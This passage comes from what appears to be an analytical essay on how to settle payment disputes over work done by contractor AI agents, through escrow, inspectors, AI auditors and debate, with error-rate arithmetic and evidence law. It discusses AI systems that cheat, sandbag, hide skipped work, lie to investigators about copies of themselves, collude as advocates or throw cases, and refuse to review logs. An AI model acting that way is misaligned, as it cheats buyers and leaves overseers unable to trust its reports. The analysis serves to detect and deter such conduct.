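OpenAI seems to have been unusually cooperative, and the investigators praise it for sharing so much. A company defending a payment claim would have less reason to cooperate. If it alone chose which logs the buyer's advocate could see, the advocate might never learn that module 617 was worth asking about. An escrow agent could instead hold one copy of the record and give both advocates the same search tools, time and budget.

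### Doubts about AI investigators

The three investigators could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They give reasons to distrust its help. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data, and some went unnoticed for a while. It also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When a second copy was asked to review the same behaviour, it suggested that the first had overstated the concern.

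The third worry was that GPT-5.6 Sol might be lying to the investigators, since about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The investigators did not notice any lies, but they are not confident that they would have. In a payment dispute, the buyer should avoid using the model that did the work to search the record.

Human checking was of limited help because the AI helpers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they also say the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

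Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on agent logs that human reviewers had already labelled. When set to flag 5 per cent of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80 per cent of cases of *sandbagging*, in which an AI system deliberately performs below its ability. Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs, though they might have complied with a different prompt.

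If the software contract produced a separate log for each module, an auditor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 51 of the 1,024 modules even if the contractor AI had been honest throughout. Having an expert spend an hour on each flagged module would cost 7,650 dollars. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case. This is another reason to prefer deductions to an all-or-nothing payment.

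### An inspector with standing access

The parties could admit a neutral inspector from the start, instead of giving two advocates the record after a dispute begins. The inspector could see how the logs were produced and ask for any missing ones while they still existed. The inspector could also read material that the contractor AI's operator would never hand to a customer.

Anthropic began an arrangement of this kind with METR in October 2026, although its purpose is to assess risks from AI, not to settle contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious users or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six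 METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot block their reports.

The earlier terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. Still, a reviewer who sees only one party's written account is unlikely to find what that party left out.

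More access has not made the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written under the new arrangement, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

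That may be enough for a public risk assessment, but a party that loses 100,000 dollars will want to challenge the evidence against it. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an opposing advocate would be most useful in such cases. A contract could have the inspector vouch for the full record and let both sides' advocates argue about what it means on a secure system. Only the copy of the ruling that leaves the system would be redacted.

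The inspector's independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

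The Hugging Face investigators reported a related pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector who depends on one party's goodwill for the next job faces a similar pressure. In a commercial contract, both parties could choose and pay the inspector, and the contractor AI's operator could forfeit its claim to payment if it withdrew the inspector's access.

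### Postponing the ruling

Some allegations, especially of concealment, may be impossible to decide with present tools. Redwood Research suggests leaving these for later. The developer would keep the AI system's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, along with important conversations and records of its actions. The money would stay in escrow. Once trustworthy AI systems and better methods of examining a model's internal workings exist, they would be used to find out whether the system had sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas.

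This could reveal motives, which debate over an incomplete log cannot do. It could also deter cheating now, if the contractor AI expects the later tools to work. But someone has to wait for the money, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan fails for an AI system that strongly prefers to get resources early.

Suppose 100,000 dollars sits in escrow for ten years and earns 5 per cent a year. The value of that money to the contractor today depends on how likely the contractor thinks payment is and on its annual discount rate, which is the extra return it would need to accept a year's wait.

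| Annual discount rate | Expected chance of payment | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | $100,000 |
| 5% | 60% | $60,000 |
| 20% | 100% | $26,300 |
| 20% | 60% | $15,800 |

An ordinary company that runs a contractor AI has wages and computing bills to pay, so it is likely to be nearer the bottom of the table. For the software review, the parties could release most of the price once a judge had decided what can be established from the logs, and hold back a smaller sum in case concealment is found later. Building contracts already use a *retention*, a small part of the price that the client keeps until the period for reporting defects ends.

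Missing records are a more basic problem, because no later tool can recover an entry that nobody made. A model's weights usually stay the same while it works, so what it noticed in module 212 may have existed only in its working context, the text and intermediate results it had in memory at the time. If only the weights were saved, a later investigator could learn how the model tends to behave but not what it noticed that day. Even a complete archive with a 2 per cent chance of loss each year would have only an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten years.

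Whoever keeps the archive may have a reason to lose records. In Redwood Research's plan, the developer holds them and would be better off without them if they showed the AI system had earned its money. In the software dispute, the contractor AI's operator holds them and might benefit from losing evidence of a breach. A third party should therefore keep a copy, and the contract should count any loss of records against whichever side caused it.

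Finally, the AI system may doubt that it will receive the money. Escrow prevents the buyer from spending it, but people will run the later inquiry and decide what counts as keeping the bargain. Researchers also teach AI systems false facts in some experiments, so a system could reasonably suspect that the escrow account is fictional.

Redwood Research notes that a larger payment can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly large offer can itself look like a trick. It recommends paying at once whenever an AI system can immediately show that a deal has improved its behaviour, so that later systems see that people keep their promises. Setting up endowments and legal arrangements in advance would also help, because people who did not intend to pay would be less likely to go to that expense.

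## Error rates, the standard of proof and what honesty pays

Parties who cannot wait ten years for payment need a ruling from the judges available now. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, about 58 per cent of people chose the right answer after the main debate, and panels of three, with votes weighted by confidence, were right 65 per cent of the time. What these figures mean for a payment depends on how likely it is that a breach occurred when the judge finds one, and on whether a contractor AI earns more by working honestly or by cheating.

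### How far to trust a finding of breach

Suppose 100 of 1,000 disputed jobs involve a real breach, and the judge is equally accurate whether or not there was a breach. A judge who is right 65 per cent of the time finds a breach in 65 of those 100 jobs, but also in 315 of the 900 jobs without one. Only 65 of the 380 findings of breach are correct, or 17 per cent. At 85 per cent accuracy, 85 of 220 findings are correct, or 39 per cent.

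By Bayes' rule, a finding of breach multiplies the prior odds of breach by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the judge's accuracy. The prior odds here are 1 to 9, so accuracy must exceed 90 per cent before a finding makes breach more likely than not. If the contract sets the standard of proof at 75 per cent, accuracy must exceed 96 per cent.

A judge who knew these figures could not find a breach on the ordinary civil standard merely because one advocate had seemed more convincing. The share of disputes that involve a breach matters as much as the judge's accuracy. If half of all disputes involved a breach, a judge with 65 per cent accuracy would be right in 65 per cent of findings of breach. If only one in ten did, a judge with 85 per cent accuracy would be right in about 39 per cent of them.

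### When honesty pays

Let *w* be the contractor AI's payment and *s* the amount it saves by cheating. It receives the payment with probability *p* if it works honestly and *q* if it does not. Honesty pays when

*w*(*p* − *q*) ≥ *s*.

If every job goes to the judge, *p* is the judge's accuracy and *q* is the error rate. With *s* at 30,000 dollars and accuracy at 58 per cent, *p* − *q* is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, so *w* must be at least 187,500 dollars. The minimum falls to 100,000 dollars at 65 per cent accuracy and about 43,000 at 85 per cent. The software review's price of 100,000 dollars is therefore just enough at 65 per cent accuracy and far too low at 58.

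These amounts are the *stake*, the difference between what the contractor AI ends up with after winning and after losing. The price does not have to match them. The parties can raise the stake by adding a penalty, or lower it by guaranteeing part of the price whatever the ruling. An honest contractor loses the stake whenever the judge wrongly finds a breach.

| Judge's accuracy | Stake needed | Honest contractor's average loss from wrong rulings | Findings of breach that are right |
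|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | $187,500 | $78,750 | 13% |
| 65% | $100,000 | $35,000 | 17% |
| 85% | $42,900 | $6,400 | 39% |
| 95% | $33,300 | $1,700 | 68% |

At 58 per cent accuracy, deterring cheating on a contract priced at 100,000 dollars would require a penalty of 87,500 dollars in addition to loss of the price. An honest contractor would then receive 21,250 dollars on average. Honest work costs at least 30,000 dollars if cheating saves that much, so the contractor would lose money and refuse the job. A contractor with costs of 60,000 dollars would need a price of 138,750 dollars at 58 per cent accuracy and about 66,400 dollars at 85 per cent.

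If the stake is too small, false findings drive out honest contractors first, because a cheat spends less on each job and so loses less when it goes unpaid. False findings matter even more in deals with misaligned AI systems, because a system that expects people to find it in breach whatever it does has little reason to give up sabotage. The calculation also assumes that whoever chooses how to do the work responds to money, which is probably true of a company that runs a contractor AI but may not be true of an AI system.

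### Why quiz accuracy is a rough stand-in

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, one of the two statements was always true, so a judge could succeed by picking the more plausible one. In a payment dispute, both sides may be wrong. For example, the buyer may claim that the contractor AI skipped 40 modules, and the contractor may say it skipped none, when it actually skipped 12.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the two error rates separately. A judge who catches half of all breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 2 per cent of honest jobs would score 74 per cent on a quiz with equal numbers of breaches and honest jobs. So would a judge who is right 74 per cent of the time about both kinds of job. If one disputed job in ten involves a breach, 74 per cent of the first judge's findings of breach would be right, but only 24 per cent of the second's. Both judges create the same incentive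 to work honestly, because *p* − *q* is 0.48 for each. Quiz scores are therefore a better guide to incentives than to how far anyone should trust a particular ruling.

A judge may also assess the work accurately but misjudge whether it was done honestly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an AI system and its auditor when debate, or some other review, returns an unreliable verdict. It allows for a system that tries to answer truthfully but gets the answer wrong, or tries to answer falsely but gets it right. If 10 per cent of honest reviews produce bad software, 10 per cent of dishonest ones produce good software, and the judge looks only at the software, the gap between *p* and *q* shrinks by a fifth. The stake needed at 65 per cent accuracy then rises from 100,000 to 125,000 dollars.

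Most jobs never reach a judge, which can help honest contractors greatly. Suppose buyers dispute half of the dishonest jobs and a tenth of the honest ones. If the judge is right 65 per cent of the time, an honest contractor is paid 96.5 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 67.5 per cent. The stake needed barely changes, at about 103,400 dollars, but the honest contractor's average loss falls from 35,000 dollars to 3,600. If one job in ten is dishonest, about half of the findings of breach are now right. Automatically searching the log to screen out groundless complaints before they reach the judge could therefore help more than improving the debate.

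### Penalties, audits and second hearings

Larger penalties can make up for rare detection, but only to a point. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calculates the penalty needed to deter misreporting as the gain divided by the chance of being caught. A gain of 30,000 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of being caught would require a penalty of 3 million dollars. The paper concludes that when detection is this rare, the parties must either improve their checking or accept a risk that no financial penalty can cover. An AI system with few assets could not pay such a sum, so the parties would need a *bond*, money that the contractor deposits with an escrow agent before starting work.

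*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) notes that if tests are noisy, any penalty will sometimes fall on a truthful agent. It instead uses *proper scoring rules*, which pay most on average for an honest estimate. For example, the contractor AI could state the probability that a module is clean. The buyer would then test the module and pay 98 dollars, less 98 times the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if clean, 0 if not). If the true probability is 70 per cent, stating 70 per cent earns 77 dollars on average, and stating 100 per cent earns 69.

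The buyer could also use rare but accurate audits. Having an expert repeat the software review costs 153,600 dollars, so auditing a random one in ten jobs this way costs an average of 15,360 dollars a job. If the audits are 95 per cent accurate and the buyer pays for every job that isn't audited, the stake must be about 333,300 dollars. The honest contractor's average loss is still only 1,700 dollars, because the stake is ten times as large but is at risk a tenth as often. But the contractor needs a bond of more than 233,000 dollars to take a job that pays 100,000.

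*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that a buyer who can commit to random inspections can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more after a good inspection, so no contract is the best one. At the extreme, the contractor almost never gets paid but stands to win an enormous sum. The paper finds that two limits each solve this problem. Either the buyer does not commit to inspection probabilities in advance, or it never pays more for inspected work than for uninspected work. The second limit suits the software review, since an inspection mostly reveals reasons to pay less. In one of the paper's examples, though, random inspection under this limit lowers the buyer's total cost by only about 3 per cent compared with a fixed inspection rule.

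Checking can also use up everything the parties gain from the contract. Garbuz and colleagues give the example of work that is worth 2 to the buyer, costs the contractor 1 and costs 1 to inspect. The contractor will not do the work unless it is inspected, but paying for both the work and the inspection leaves the buyer with no gain.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lets the auditor choose a separate audit probability for each kind of report. A buyer could therefore audit claims of complete work more often than reports that admit to unexamined modules. Reputation may also replace some auditing. *AME* (2026) simulated 100 software agents that learned over 500 rounds whether honesty or cheating earned them more. Adding reputation to the penalties had about the same effect as raising the audit rate from 10 to 14 per cent.

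For skipped work, a small spot check does better than any of the debate figures above. To save 30,000 dollars on a 100,000-dollar job, the contractor AI has to skip at least three modules in ten, assuming that all modules cost the same and the job costs no more than its price. Suppose an expert examines ten random modules for 1,500 dollars, misjudges 1 per cent of modules, and reports a breach if at least two look skipped. This would catch about 86 per cent of contractors that skip three modules in ten and accuse 0.4 per cent of honest ones. The stake needed would be about 35,200 dollars, and if one job in ten were dishonest, 96 per cent of breach findings would be right. Spot checks are much weaker against a contractor that skips only a few modules, and they do not reveal concealment.

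When only a judge can decide a dispute, a second hearing protects honest contractors. Suppose the contractor AI loses only if two independent judges, each right 65 per cent of the time, both find a breach. An honest contractor then loses 12 per cent of the time instead of 35, and a cheat loses 42 per cent of the time instead of 65. The gap is still 30 percentage points, so the required stake is still 100,000 dollars, but the honest contractor's average loss falls from 35,000 dollars to 12,250. The benefit disappears if the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first.

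Letting judges decline to rule has a similar effect but weakens deterrence. Carro and colleagues' judges were right in 61.3 per cent of all judgments and in 75 per cent of those made with high confidence, which were 27.6 per cent of the total. If only confident rulings counted, and the contractor AI were paid in all other cases, the stake needed would rise from about 132,700 to 217,400 dollars. Honest contractors would still lose less on average, about 15,000 dollars instead of 51,400. These estimates assume that judges are confident equally often about honest and dishonest jobs. If the amount in dispute justifies the fee, sending undecided cases to an expert would be better than paying the contractor in all of them.

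### Who should bear the burden of proof

Claimants usually have to prove their case, so the burden would fall on a buyer alleging breach. The assumed 10 per cent breach rate also supports this, because when the judge is undecided, the contractor is probably honest. But the contractor AI has most of the evidence, and the buyer cannot prove the contents of logs it has never seen.

A sceptical judge can sometimes solve this without moving the whole burden of proof. If the contractor AI refuses to produce a log that the judge knows it has for module 617, the judge can assume that the log shows the worst. Any contractor with a better log will then produce it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the judge reasons this way and knows enough about the facts and the parties' interests. Competition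 is not generally enough to make up for a less informed or less sophisticated judge, although the judge needs to know less when the parties' interests are strongly opposed.

This reasoning fails if the log may never have existed, because an honest contractor without a log looks the same as one hiding it. The contract should therefore require a log from the start. Then the contractor AI could lose its payment for any module whose log it cannot produce (the burden of production), while the buyer would have to prove any breach it claims the logs show (the burden of persuasion).

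Kenton and colleagues told their AI judge to accept well-known undergraduate mathematics without proof, but to reject any solution that cited an advanced outside result without proving it. In the software dispute, the judge could similarly accept routine log entries but disregard the claim that module 617 duplicates module 212 until the contractor AI supplied the comparison.

Moving the burden of proof to the contractor AI improves incentives only if the judge is undecided more often about dishonest work than about honest work. If the judge is undecided in 20 per cent of cases of each kind, the move hurts honest and dishonest contractors equally and leaves *p* − *q* unchanged. If cheats keep poor records, so that the judge is undecided in 40 per cent of their cases but only 5 per cent of honest contractors' cases, the move adds 35 percentage points to *p* − *q*.

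Evidence can also deter cheating through what it costs to produce. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, proposes making a party's fine depend on evidence that costs more to produce if the party has misbehaved. On this view, finding the truth has no direct role in deterrence. Suppose the contract requires notes on each module, and faking them costs 50 dollars more than writing them during a real examination. Skipping 300 modules would then save 15,000 dollars instead of 30,000, which halves the stake needed at every level of accuracy. But a capable AI system may be able to fake such notes for almost nothing.

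### Why pay for two advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a well-known argument for having two advocates search the record instead of one neutral investigator, which Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain and extend in *Sequential Advocacy*. Courts can see a decision more easily than they can measure the effort behind it, so payment has to depend on the decision. An investigator who finds evidence for both sides leaves the decision where it started, because the evidence cancels out, and so earns no more than one who finds nothing. An investigator who discovered that module 617 was open for only two seconds would therefore lose by looking for an innocent explanation. Two advocates with opposite goals each have a reason to keep looking.

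Contracts with two advocates can cost less if the advocates take turns searching for evidence. If both search at once, one may find evidence early and leave the other with little hope of winning. To keep the other searching, the contract must also pay for a draw, which rewards advocates who did nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that letting one advocate finish first avoids the need to pay for a draw, because the second advocate's fee can then depend on what the first has found. Suppose there is an even chance that useful evidence exists for each side and, if it does, an even chance of finding it in each of two rounds. By their formulas, each advocate earns a surplus of 4.25 times the cost of a round when they search together, and 0.5 times when they take turns. Taking turns doubles the time, but a delay of a few hours would matter little with AI advocates.

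Advocates also spend money to make weak evidence look strong. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, model an arbiter setting damages. A party heard alone exaggerates by one unit, and the arbiter expects this and corrects for it. When the arbiter hears both sides and averages their claims, exaggeration moves the award only half as far, so each side exaggerates half as much. Because the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, the two sides together waste half as much as one party alone. If the parties testify in turn, they can both be truthful, because an exaggeration by the first would provoke one from the second.

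Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, compare two ways of deciding who testifies. In the adversarial procedure, each party decides whether to testify, and in the inquisitorial procedure, the judge decides whom to hear. If nobody can lie, a party in the adversarial procedure testifies only when the truth would improve on the award it expects by more than testifying costs. Suppose the judge would otherwise deduct 4,000 dollars from the price and testifying costs 500. The buyer then testifies only if the right deduction is above 4,500, and the contractor AI only if it is below 3,500. The inquisitorial procedure works better when accuracy matters either very little or a great deal, and the adversarial procedure works better in between. But if testimony is cheap and the parties spend heavily on exaggeration, the inquisitorial procedure is always better, because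 the judge can order both sides to testify. AI advocates make testimony very cheap, so this result favours letting the judge decide whom to hear.

These models assume that a party loses something by exaggerating. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) notes that if the two sides lose nothing by lying and want opposite outcomes, the judge learns nothing from them. If they do lose something by lying, the judge learns part of the truth and divides the burden of proof according to what each side stands to gain and what it would lose by lying. An AI advocate can write a false argument as easily as a true one, so the procedure has to put liars at a disadvantage, by fining false statements or checking every quotation against the record.

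### When cross-examination makes rulings worse

*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) shows how cross-examination, which lawyers often praise as a way to discover the truth, can obscure it. In the paper's model, a plaintiff and a defendant each pay to search for evidence, which they can hide but not forge. When the plaintiff produces one helpful document and the defendant has no evidence to answer it, the judge may wonder whether the plaintiff is hiding another document. Cross-examination tests this, and the defendant's lawyer designs the test to make the plaintiff fail as often as possible while the judge still takes failure seriously.

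In *redirect examination*, the plaintiff's own lawyer then asks follow-up questions to repair the damage. The table gives the results of one numerical example.

| | No cross-examination | Cross-examination only | With redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 85.6% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50.3% | 30.8% | 41.2% |
| Honest plaintiff fails the questioning | | 44.0% | 4.8% |
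| Plaintiff hiding evidence fails it | | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Judge rules correctly | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

If both sides searched for evidence as hard as before, cross-examination alone would turn some wrong rulings for the plaintiff into wrong rulings for the defendant, leaving the total number of errors unchanged. It reduces accuracy because both sides search less and evidence is lost. The defendant searches less because questioning is a substitute, and the plaintiff because winning has become harder. Redirect examination does not always restore the lost accuracy. With a different set of possible questions, rulings were right 76.8 per cent of the time without any questioning, 71.7 per cent with cross-examination alone and 76.0 per cent with redirect added.

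*Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) gives a starker example about medical malpractice. Without cross-examination, the defendant has a 70 per cent chance of finding an old medical record that would undermine the claim. When cross-examination is allowed, the defendant stops looking and instead asks questions that make 92.3 per cent of patients with nothing to hide look deceitful. The judge's error rate rises from 20.9 to 33.4 per cent.

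A buyer's advocate could face the same temptation, because asking a saved copy of the contractor AI thousands of leading questions is easier than understanding a long log. The contract could require the buyer's advocate to file the log entries it relies on before it asks any questions, and give the contractor AI's advocate the last turn. Alternatively, the judge could ask the questions. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, neutral questioning by the judge works as well as cross-examination followed by redirect.

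### Advocates that collude

Every argument for using advocates assumes that they really oppose each other. If they care about something beyond the dispute, debate is no longer the zero-sum game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse. Two copies of one model might take turns losing across many cases, perhaps without exchanging messages, since each can predict what the other will do. Advocates built from different models could both prefer rulings that favour AI systems. The buyer's advocate would then argue competently but never mention module 617.

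A buyer's advocate that deliberately loses cases would undo the benefit of an accurate judge. Suppose the judge is right 85 per cent of the time, but the advocate deliberately loses half of the cases in which the contractor AI cheated. A cheat's chance of payment rises from 15 to 57.5 per cent, and the stake needed to deter cheating rises from 42,900 to about 109,100 dollars. The judge would notice nothing unusual, because a deliberately lost case looks like one in which the contractor was honest.

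Copies of one model can also be poor opponents even if they don't collude. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports transcripts in which debaters repeated each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking the facts independently. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect on questions without an agreed right answer. If a model tends to believe that AI contractors are honest, the copy arguing for the buyer starts at a disadvantage in every dispute.

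Using models from different developers is a safeguard, but it makes equal skill on both sides harder to achieve. The parties could choose two models that persuade test judges about equally often. They should also keep the advocates from sharing memory or sending each other anything that the judge cannot read. Each advocate's reward should depend only on the current dispute. The buyer, or an outside investigator working for a bounty, should be free to submit evidence that the buyer's advocate left out.

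*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* proposes fixing bad debates differently, by rewarding both sides for helping the judge. This removes the incentive to mislead, but it also removes the rivalry that gives them a reason not to collude.

Planted cases could expose an advocate that loses on purpose. An escrow agent would mix in disputes over jobs where it knows the contractor skipped work, and check whether the buyer's advocate finds the evidence. If one dispute in ten is planted, an advocate that always holds back has a 12 per cent chance of going undetected over 20 disputes, and one that holds back half the time has a 36 per cent chance. The planted cases must look real, because an advocate that can recognise them will argue honestly in those and collude in the rest.

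## Using such procedures in court, arbitration and escrow

The result of an AI debate can serve as evidence, as argument or as the decision itself, and the law treats each use differently. If an expert testifies to a debate's finding that module 617 was unread, that finding is evidence, and the judge must first consider whether the method is reliable. If the buyer's lawyer uses an AI advocate to find the two-second log entry and shows it to the court, the log is the evidence and the AI has contributed only argument. If the contract requires an escrow agent to pay whoever wins the debate, the result is the decision. A US federal court could accept the second use today. The third needs the parties' agreement, so it is better suited to arbitration and escrow.

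### Expert evidence in US federal courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors as a guide for judging a method's reliability, and no single factor is decisive.

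| *Daubert* factor | The verdict of an AI debate |
|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers have tested debate on stories, science facts and maths problems, but not on whether an AI contractor did its work |
| Peer review and publication | Many studies exist, with conflicting results |
| Known or potential error rate | People were wrong 42 per cent of the time in Carro and colleagues' main debate; one AI judge was wrong about 2 per cent of the time on invented continents |
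| Standards controlling its use | None in common; experiments differ in length, number of turns and type of judge |
| General acceptance | Researchers still disagree about when debate helps |

A judge would therefore have good reason to exclude a debate verdict offered on its own. The biggest problem is the error rate, because it has to describe the procedure the party used, with the same models and the same kinds of judge and question. A party could measure this rate by running the same debate procedure on, say, 200 sample modules, some of them deliberately skipped. If the verdict was wrong ten times, the error rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 per cent. The other side would reply, perhaps correctly, that planted skips are easier to spot than real ones.

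A machine-checked proof would fare much better, because the expert would mainly have to explain whether the formal statement matches what the contract promised. The same goes for comparing the fingerprints of two logs.

Using AI for argument avoids most of this, because a lawyer's statements are not evidence and nobody has to prove that the AI behind them is reliable. The lawyer is still responsible for any false statements. The log must still be authentic, but Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a record generated by an electronic process instead of testifying about it in court.

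The contractor AI's own notes are harder to use as evidence, because their role depends on what they are offered to prove. If the operator offers a note that module 212 is clean to prove that the module is clean, the note amounts to an AI's opinion. The buyer might instead offer an earlier note that mentions a flaw, solely to prove that the AI wrote it before the report, which omitted the flaw. That use doesn't require anyone to trust the AI's judgment.

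### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers AI output when an expert relies on it, but does not clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. He gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, which no evidence rule squarely prevents.

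Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output. It is not in force and may never be. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and in June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal rules sent the proposal back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* had estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether courts need the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

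The latest draft is still a useful guide to what a cautious court might ask for. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the party offering AI output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to describe how the system reliably produced it. The court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. Some commenters wanted to allow unbiased validation tests in place of the expert, and the 200-module test would count as one if a neutral body ran it.

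Opponents of the rule object to it for different reasons. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant. Another objection, made in a submission in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), was that readers had to work out how vocabulary meant for human experts applies to machines. The new draft spells out the four requirements but keeps nearly the same vocabulary.

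Furman's committee and Bellin disagree about whether to apply the hearsay rule to AI. The rule generally stops a witness from repeating what somebody else said as proof that it was true. The committee thinks the rule is unlikely to fit AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

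The committee's premise is weaker than it looks, because an advocate could question a saved copy of the system, as Barnes and colleagues proposed. But the copy would not be under oath or face punishment for perjury, so questioning it would test whether its answers are consistent better than whether they are sincere.

### Judges on machine decisions

In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, argues that machines may decide disputes if the parties give fully informed consent, but that courts should not impose such decisions on anyone else. He expects many litigants to consent once machines prove at least as reliable as people. A machine could rule in minutes at little or no cost. He points out that eBay already handles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly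 90 per cent of them without human intervention.

Vos objects to compulsion on legal grounds. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he doubts that an AI system can ever be one, though he notes that others disagree. He thinks replacing human judges in court would certainly need legislation, and asks whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human.

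Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, is more sceptical. His concerns, as Vos lists them, include poor training data, built-in bias, invented facts, breaches of confidence, and users who do not understand how the system works. Bell also distrusts how confidently AI systems answer and how easily they change those answers when challenged. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the AI judge reversed most of its rulings, which supports that last point.

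Vos responds to the point about bias by saying that people are biased too, which is fair for a single case. But an AI judge that decides many cases can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas different human judges make different mistakes.

For Vos, the hardest line to draw is between a machine that decides and one that assists. A judge who receives 1,000 recommended decisions will come under pressure to approve them without much checking. Debate has an advantage because it gives the judge two opposing accounts instead of one recommendation, but the judge still needs enough time to check the log entries that each side cites.

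### Arbitration and expert determination

Parties who agree to arbitrate can choose their arbitrator, their rules of evidence and the length of the hearing. *Daubert* does not bind arbitrators unless the parties agree that it should. A software contract signed today could therefore provide for a debate between AI advocates before a human arbitrator.

Some legal limits apply whatever the contract says. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a US court can set an award aside for fraud, for evident partiality, for refusing to hear material evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. England's Arbitration Act 1996 requires the tribunal to act fairly and give each side a reasonable opportunity to put its case, and the parties cannot waive this. The New York Convention, which most countries have joined, lets courts refuse to enforce a foreign award if a party could not present its case,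 if the procedure was not the one the parties agreed, or if enforcement would offend public policy. Vos thinks the public policy ground could make machine-made awards less attractive.

A carelessly drafted debate clause could violate any of these limits. A rigid word limit might keep out material evidence. An AI judge might appear partial if the same company built the contractor AI. If the contract names a model and its developer retires it, a ruling by the replacement might not follow the agreed procedure. French law on domestic arbitration requires the arbitrator to be a natural person, so an AI system could not fill that role.

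Courts generally will not set an award aside because the arbitrator got the facts wrong. If an arbitrator is right 65 per cent of the time, nearly all of the mistaken awards will stand. Arbitration law protects the fairness of the hearing far more than the accuracy of the result, so the parties have to provide for accuracy themselves when they draft the arbitration clause.

*Expert determination* often suits a narrow technical question better, such as whether the contractor AI examined module 617. The parties appoint a specialist and agree to be bound by the answer. English courts generally interfere only for fraud, bias or a departure from the expert's instructions, or for an obvious error if the contract allows it. The expert need not hold a hearing unless the contract requires one, so the contract has to state each side's right to reply. The New York Convention does not cover these decisions,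 and a winner may have to sue for the money, though this matters less if an escrow agent already holds it.

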